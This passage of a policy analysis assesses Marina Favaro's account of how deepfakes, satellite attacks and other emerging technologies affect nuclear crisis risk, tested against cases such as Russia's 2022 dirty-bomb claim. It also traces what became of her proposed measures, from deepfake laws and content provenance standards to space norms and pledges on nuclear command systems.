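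A false claim made in October 2022 had more serious consequences. Russia's defence minister told NATO counterparts by telephone that Ukraine planned to use a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. A Russian general then said that work on it was in its "final stage", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). Matthew Bunn, who annotated Russia's letter to the UN Security Council for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found that there was never any evidence for the claim. Detector Media reported that Britain's representative at the Security Council called the discussion a "waste of time".

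Western leaders were still alarmed. CSIS's *Six Days in October* describes the episode as possibly the most dangerous nuclear crisis the United States had faced in decades. American officials had also learned of conversations within the Russian military about using nuclear weapons, and feared that Moscow was preparing an excuse to use them. Polina Sinovets, whose article Drollette summarises, argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance, and so protect Russian troops as they withdrew across the Dnipro.

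Favaro's argument does not cover this mechanism. The story raised the danger because Western officials did not believe it and asked why Russia was telling it. Better detection or more secure communications would not have helped, because the caller really was the defence minister, and a secure channel can confirm who is speaking but not whether the claim is true.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest test, because both states have nuclear weapons. A deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets drew hundreds of thousands of views, and several Indian news outlets repeated it. Indian television also reported a naval attack on Karachi that never took place. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by quoting a fake front page of a British newspaper. False material therefore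 fooled journalists and at least one senior official. But there is no public evidence that either government ordered an attack because of it, and the two armies arranged the ceasefire over their existing hotline. The case is only mildly reassuring, since both governments keep their deliberations secret and the fighting lasted four days.

An older case is closer to what Favaro feared. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Asif replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. Ordinary text, without a deepfake, was enough to provoke a nuclear threat from a senior official, but there was no crisis at the time.

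None of these cases shows wormhole escalation. The 2016 exchange jumped straight to nuclear threats but went no further than words, and the alarm of October 2022 came during a large war. The escalation Hersman describes is still possible, but these cases do little to show how likely it is.

### Overconfidence and politics

Favaro's later work gives more weight to a different danger, overconfidence in advanced technology. *False Sense of Supremacy* (Favaro and Williams, 2023) examines emerging technologies and the war in Ukraine. Tracy, in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, summarises their view that faulty expectations of technological supremacy made Russia too confident of a quick victory and helped start the war. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) also uses the phrase "false sense of supremacy", applying it to states that believe their advanced weapons let them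 control escalation, and warns that this belief tends to make them more aggressive.

The wargame supports this view, and so does Tracy's own study of four Russian weapons, two of them hypersonic missiles. All four performed better or worse than observers had expected. The two dangers are compatible, because overconfidence about Ukraine explains how a war began, while Favaro's survey was about what would make an existing crisis worse. A leader might also trust a forged report because it came from an impressive new system. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how users can trust such systems more than their performance justifies, and gives missile-launch detection as a case where the consequences could be serious.

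Other writers doubt that technology is the main cause of nuclear danger. Trinkunas and Lin cite Matthew Kroenig, who is sceptical that new technologies will matter more than politics and geopolitics. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022) accepts that strategic, legal, moral and emotional factors may dominate many decisions. The cases above mostly fit this view. The dirty-bomb claim was frightening because Russia had been making nuclear threats and was losing ground. The same claim from a friendly state would have caused little more than confusion.

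Some major assessments don't treat deepfakes separately. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023) has chapters on autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and automated nuclear command, but none on deepfakes. The 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable that Trinkunas and Lin introduced has no essay on them either. Its contributors are mostly pessimistic about the short to medium term. They expect new technologies to create incentives to strike first, cause misperception and accidents, and worsen the biases of leaders under stress. Yet Trinkunas and Lin observe that the use of new technologies in combat in Ukraine has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation.

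The omission suggests that specialists have not agreed that deepfakes are a leading danger, although the 2021 ranking might imply that they have. The omission hardly means that the editors thought the subject trivial, since Lin's article on AI and disinformation appeared the same year.

### False information and too little time

Favaro's argument is most persuasive when she warns about distorted information combined with short decision times, although her survey could not test this. In the cases above, people usually had time to check the information. Zelensky answered the forged video within a few hours, and Western governments had days to examine the dirty-bomb claim.

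A nuclear warning allows much less time. An American intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour, Dumbacher notes, and a leader who plans to launch before enemy missiles land has only minutes to decide. Even a forgery that would be exposed within an hour could do its damage before then. Time pressure also makes people more likely to rely on mental shortcuts, as Trinkunas and Lin point out, just when they most need to weigh conflicting evidence.

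The risk therefore depends largely on whether a state has to decide so fast, because a state that can wait has time to find out that a report is false. Dumbacher acknowledges that US policy lets the president wait until after an enemy weapon has struck, and Trinkunas and Lin argue that relying on submarines and aircraft instead of fixed missiles would make waiting safer.

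## The proposed risk-reduction measures and what became of them

Most of Favaro's recommendations are meant to make information more reliable or to discourage states from building or using the technologies that worry her. None would require a nuclear state to give its own leaders more time before they launch. She mentions taking weapons off alert as one option in the wider debate, but does not adopt it.

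Favaro argues that each cluster of technologies needs its own measures. Treaties can limit missiles because inspectors can count them, but inspectors can't count forged videos or malicious code. She therefore proposes export controls for hypersonic missiles, laws and education for deepfakes, and agreed rules of behaviour for much activity in space.

She does not follow the principle very strictly. Rules of behaviour appear under three of the four clusters, and a promise not to attack NC3 appears under *illuminate*, although it would mainly restrain the jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons in *distort* and *compress*. The experts scored only the technologies, so the survey offers no evidence about which measures would work.

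### Detecting and labelling deepfakes

Favaro wanted better training data and more money for detection software, because far more had gone into making fakes than into catching them. She worried most that forgers would keep adapting. In April 2026 the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, launched a pilot that searches the internet for fake audio and video of candidates. That may help in a campaign that lasts weeks, but a leader with minutes to judge a missile warning needs an answer much sooner and with far more confidence.

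She also pointed to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded by Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. C2PA sets technical standards for proving where genuine material came from, so that people don't have to recognise every fake. A camera or editing program attaches a record of a file's origin and edits, then signs it with a cryptographic key. If someone later alters the file, the signature no longer matches.

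A missing digital signature on a video proves little unless the supposed sender always signs, because most genuine footage was never signed and a forger can remove a signature from a file. If a prime minister's office signed every video it released, an unsigned announcement of war would look suspicious. A signature would not have exposed the false "dirty bomb" claim of 2022, because that claim really did come from Russia's defence minister.

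Google, OpenAI and Meta have since joined the coalition, and in January 2025 American, British, Canadian and Australian cyber agencies published guidance encouraging organisations to use its system. In a nuclear crisis, governments would also have to trust each other's keys. A hotline already provides much of the same assurance to the few people who most need to know whether a message is real.

The third part of the plan was education, and Favaro wanted Britain's framework for basic digital skills to include spotting false information. The government announced in November 2025 that a revised school curriculum for England would teach this, with lessons due to start in 2028. Such teaching can hardly help a leader during a missile warning, especially since people are little better than chance at detecting good fakes. It might help indirectly. Favaro notes that leaders face public pressure to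 respond before anyone has checked the facts, and a more sceptical public might allow them to wait.

### Sexual deepfakes as a way into the law

Favaro's most specific legal proposal was to ban pornographic deepfakes made without consent, then other harmful uses of a person's "digital replica". The harm from such pornography was obvious, and she cited a finding that it made up 96% of deepfake videos online in 2019. It was also relevant to nuclear security, since someone could use a forgery to blackmail a woman with access to secrets.

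Britain and the United States have since passed much of the first part:

- **Online Safety Act 2023:** this made it an offence in England and Wales to share intimate images without consent, including deepfakes.
- **Data (Use and Access) Act 2025:** section 138 covers creating such images of adults, or asking someone else to create them. The Ministry of Justice (2026) brought it into force on 6 February 2026. According to DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026), a request is an offence even if nobody ever makes the image.
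- **Further British offences in 2026:** the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences aimed at the tools themselves.
- **US Take It Down Act 2025:** publishing a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult without consent can bring up to two years in prison, as Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, explains. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

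There is no evidence that Favaro's report influenced any of these laws. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, the minister responsible, Davies-Jones (2026), pointed to strong public feeling about intimate deepfakes.

The second part of Favaro's proposal has made much less progress. In a House of Lords debate on 30 November 2026, several peers called for a ban on AI fakes of politicians and candidates. The government refused, saying there was no reliable way to tell what was real (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). That reason also weakens the case for relying on detection.

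One of the peers mentioned a video from October 2025 that falsely showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party. Freeman went to the police, who said the video did not meet the legal test for a crime. Mortimer writes that the Online Safety Act probably covers only sexual deepfakes of politicians. Victims of other kinds of deepfake can sue for defamation, but this is expensive and often requires first identifying an anonymous opponent.

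The Representation of the People Bill did not address political deepfakes at its second reading, according to Full Fact's *Second reading briefing*. PoliticsHome reported that the amendments MPs were considering would probably have focused on the impersonation of candidates. A law limited to candidates would not cover a forged order from a foreign general.

Denmark has come closer to what Favaro had in mind. It has prepared changes to copyright law that would give people more control over AI copies of their voices and faces, sexual or not. Bailie notes a continuing debate about whether the new rights are needed. The rights would protect the person copied, so a president could demand the removal of a fake, but probably only after it had done its damage.

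Britain's National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, which can include misrepresentation on behalf of a foreign power. This fits Favaro's concern better than any law on sexual images. However, Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, says the offence is difficult to enforce and did not deal with political deepfakes made within the UK.

No national law could reliably restrain a foreign state in a nuclear crisis. British police can't arrest an intelligence officer in Moscow, and the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter a government prepared to risk nuclear war. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity, national borders and the difficulty of getting data from platforms can hinder prosecutions even in ordinary cases of sexual deepfakes.

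Rules for platforms are more promising, because the companies have money and staff that regulators can reach. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover over illegal intimate images. But an intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, so a 48-hour deadline for removal could be too long to help in a nuclear crisis. The laws may still make blackmail harder by giving a threatened official a crime to report.

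### Protecting satellites

Favaro recommended that manufacturers build security into warning and communications satellites from the start, and that governments spread the work across many satellites, orbits and types of sensor so that losing one would not disable the whole system. If an attacker can't disable all of a warning system, it has less reason to try, and the system's owner has less reason to panic when one part fails.

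Favaro acknowledges that every extra satellite gives an attacker another way in. Cost and weight also limit how well anyone can protect a small satellite. Britain has a further problem because it depends on American satellites for early warning and can't redesign them. The United States has moved in the direction she described, though for its own military reasons. In 2023 it launched the first satellites of a low-orbit missile-tracking network meant to supplement a small number of large satellites in higher orbits.

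Favaro also hoped that the United Nations would agree on responsible behaviour in space. Britain had led a resolution on the subject in 2020, and she wanted the resulting talks to cover electronic and cyber interference with satellites. In space, rules about behaviour have an advantage over bans on equipment, because a satellite that can repair another can also damage it. States could agree on how close one satellite may come to another without agreeing on which satellites are weapons.

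A UN working group met from 2022 to 2023 but did not agree on a report. Russia objected to the group's approach, and along with China it has long preferred a binding treaty against weapons in space. Western governments say the treaty those two countries propose would be hard to verify and would not cover missiles launched from the ground. In late 2024 the General Assembly merged two rival successor groups, one backed by Britain and one by Russia, into a single group that is due to work until 2028 and can discuss both voluntary and binding rules. The merger kept all sides in the talks but also carried over their dispute.

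States made more progress on limiting tests of anti-satellite missiles. In 2022 the United States promised not to destructively test ground-launched missiles, and the idea became a UN resolution supported by 154 states, according to Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*. Russia and China voted against the resolution, which isn't binding. A test ban would not stop a state from using a missile it already had, but it might slow the spread of the technology and prevent debris that threatens everyone's satellites.

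### Missiles, cyberattacks and lasers

Favaro proposed banning exports of complete hypersonic missiles and reviewing exports of important parts, such as engines, fuels and flight controls, case by case. She thought only the United States, Russia and China, the countries that had the missiles, would need to take part. Fewer states would then be able to threaten a neighbour with a fast, manoeuvrable attack.

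The three have not agreed to such a ban. It also would not restrict their own missiles, which are the ones most likely to matter in a crisis between major nuclear powers. Favaro lists seven other countries with research programmes, including Britain, so the three could not control the supply for long. In 2022 Britain, Australia and the United States agreed to work together on hypersonic weapons, which spreads the technology among allies.

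Favaro took up Jacquelyn Schneider's proposal that states promise not to be the first to launch a strategic cyberattack, such as one on nuclear forces or essential services. The proposal is more attractive in light of Schneider's later wargame, in which teams that could hack an enemy's nuclear command, control and communications became more willing to attack its nuclear forces. A state that kept the promise would give up that ability.

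But keeping the promise is hard to define, let alone verify. Software planted in a network to spy on it may look the same as software planted to disable it, and the victim may not learn who put it there. American policy also favours disrupting attackers in their own networks before they strike. No nuclear state appears to have made the pledge. Britain's National Cyber Force did publish an account of its principles in 2023, which slightly reduces the secrecy that Favaro thought could cause misunderstandings.

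Her other measure for the *compress* cluster was for Britain to track objects in space better, so it could tell an accident from an attack. She suggested two radars, in the Falkland Islands and northern Scotland, as a useful start. A civilian programme would make it easier to share the data. In 2024 Britain opened a National Space Operations Centre, which combines civilian and military work. This covers part of what she wanted, though tracking a satellite does not reveal what its operator intends.

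Favaro proposed limits on the number of directed energy weapons on the ground and on aircraft, and a ban or agreed rules on placing them in space. These measures were meant to reassure each side that enough of its missiles would get through after a first strike against it. She expected American resistance, because the United States has opposed limits on missile defence. In January 2025 President Donald Trump went further and ordered work on a national missile shield that would include interceptors in space.

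A simple limit on the number of lasers would also restrict those that pose no danger to another country's nuclear missiles. One example is DragonFire, which Britain plans to fit to a warship by 2027, mainly to shoot down drones and similar threats at short range. A useful limit would have to depend on a laser's power and location, which are harder to check than the number of lasers.

### Attacks on NC3 and human control

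For the *illuminate* cluster, Favaro proposed only that each of the five nuclear states in the NPT (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) promise not to target the others' NC3. She called this achievable because each state could act separately, without a treaty.

In the earlier example, warning satellites stopped working before 80% of attacks and 10% of the time otherwise, and an outage raised state A's estimate of an attack from 0.1 to 0.47. Suppose the pledge reduced the 10% to 2%. False alarms would be a fifth as common, but each outage would raise A's estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.018), or about 0.82, because innocent outages would be rarer. The pledge would probably still reduce the overall danger, but the remaining failures would be more alarming, so the states would also need a reliable way to explain them to each other.

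The main objection is that many of the same satellites and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state fighting a conventional war would have strong military reasons to attack them, even if it had promised not to. It might also disagree with its enemy about which systems the promise covered.

In January 2022 the five states jointly repeated the statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Favaro had offered that statement as a model for the new pledge. The five also said they did not aim their nuclear weapons at one another. They said nothing about sparing NC3 from cyberattacks, jamming or conventional weapons, and do not appear to have promised this since.

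They have made more progress on a different commitment, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By February 2024, four of the five had made this commitment, alone or together, according to Williams. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle. In November 2026, after talks between Trump and Xi, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

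A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons addresses the danger that a machine might launch them or replace people in the decision, but it does not protect the information those people receive. A state could keep the promise while jamming its enemy's warning satellites, and a president deceived by a forged video would still count as a human in control.

### The NPT and talks between governments

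Favaro wanted NPT members to discuss these technologies, mainly because she thought ignoring them could make nuclear use more likely. Williams found that the draft final document of the treaty's 2022 review conference used the word "technology" 27 times, but only once in connection with how emerging technologies might affect nuclear risk or disarmament. In that passage, the nuclear states would have promised to better understand and reduce their weapons' vulnerability to new technologies. The passage did not explain how they would do this, and Russia blocked the document.

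Williams proposed a working group on science and technology, led jointly by a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute similarly calls for a body within the treaty's review process to assess new technology regularly. Wan complains that diplomats still discuss nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and space in separate forums. This separation is a serious problem for the combinations of technologies that Favaro emphasizes, because different groups of negotiators might deal with a jammed satellite and a fast missile.

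Politics is an obstacle too, along with the treaty's crowded agenda and slow procedures. Many states without nuclear weapons feel that the nuclear states have neglected their promise to disarm, and they may see talks on technology as another way to avoid the subject. Smaller groups can move faster. Williams reports that Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an informal dialogue Favaro had mentioned, set up a subgroup on emerging technologies.

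Favaro also hoped that the five nuclear states would share information and agree on ways to avoid misunderstandings, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for encounters at sea in 1972. She wrote that the five states already discussed emerging technologies regularly in their talks. Three years later, Williams was still urging them to take up the subject and warned that some of the states were not ready. Their meetings depend heavily on politics and had come to a standstill in 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England.

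In 2021, Favaro thought a dialogue on strategic stability between the United States and Russia was plausible, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin started one that June. The United States suspended it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which made talks harder to hold but more necessary.

Favaro recommended that Britain work with non-nuclear states by drawing on Estonian and Dutch knowledge of cybersecurity and jointly investigating who had carried out an attack. All three countries belong to the Tallinn Mechanism, a group formed in 2023 to help Ukraine defend its civilian networks. The experience may be useful in a future crisis, but the group has no nuclear role.

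### Private companies

Favaro stressed cooperation with private firms because they, more than governments, were developing many of the ten technologies. She wanted officials to explain how another state might use a commercial product for its own purposes, and to develop protections with companies, including for NC3. She also wanted governments to hire more technologists and pay them better.

The war in Ukraine has strengthened her case. Wan points to SpaceX, whose satellites have provided communications there, as a sign that companies may take part in future conflicts. A firm that can switch a military service on or off may affect escalation without meaning to. But companies also have customers and shareholders to consider, and may not tell a government everything they know about their products' weaknesses.

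Favaro moved to the private sector herself, and by 2023 was working at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a tool developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads. The tool classifies conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects as worrying or harmless, and was right 96% of the time in early tests. Favaro, who oversaw the company's national security policy and partnerships, described the work to WIRED that October.

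This is the general kind of partnership her report recommended, but it addresses a different danger. The tool is meant to stop people from using an AI model to help build a nuclear weapon. It does not protect NC3 or help leaders tell true information from false in a crisis.
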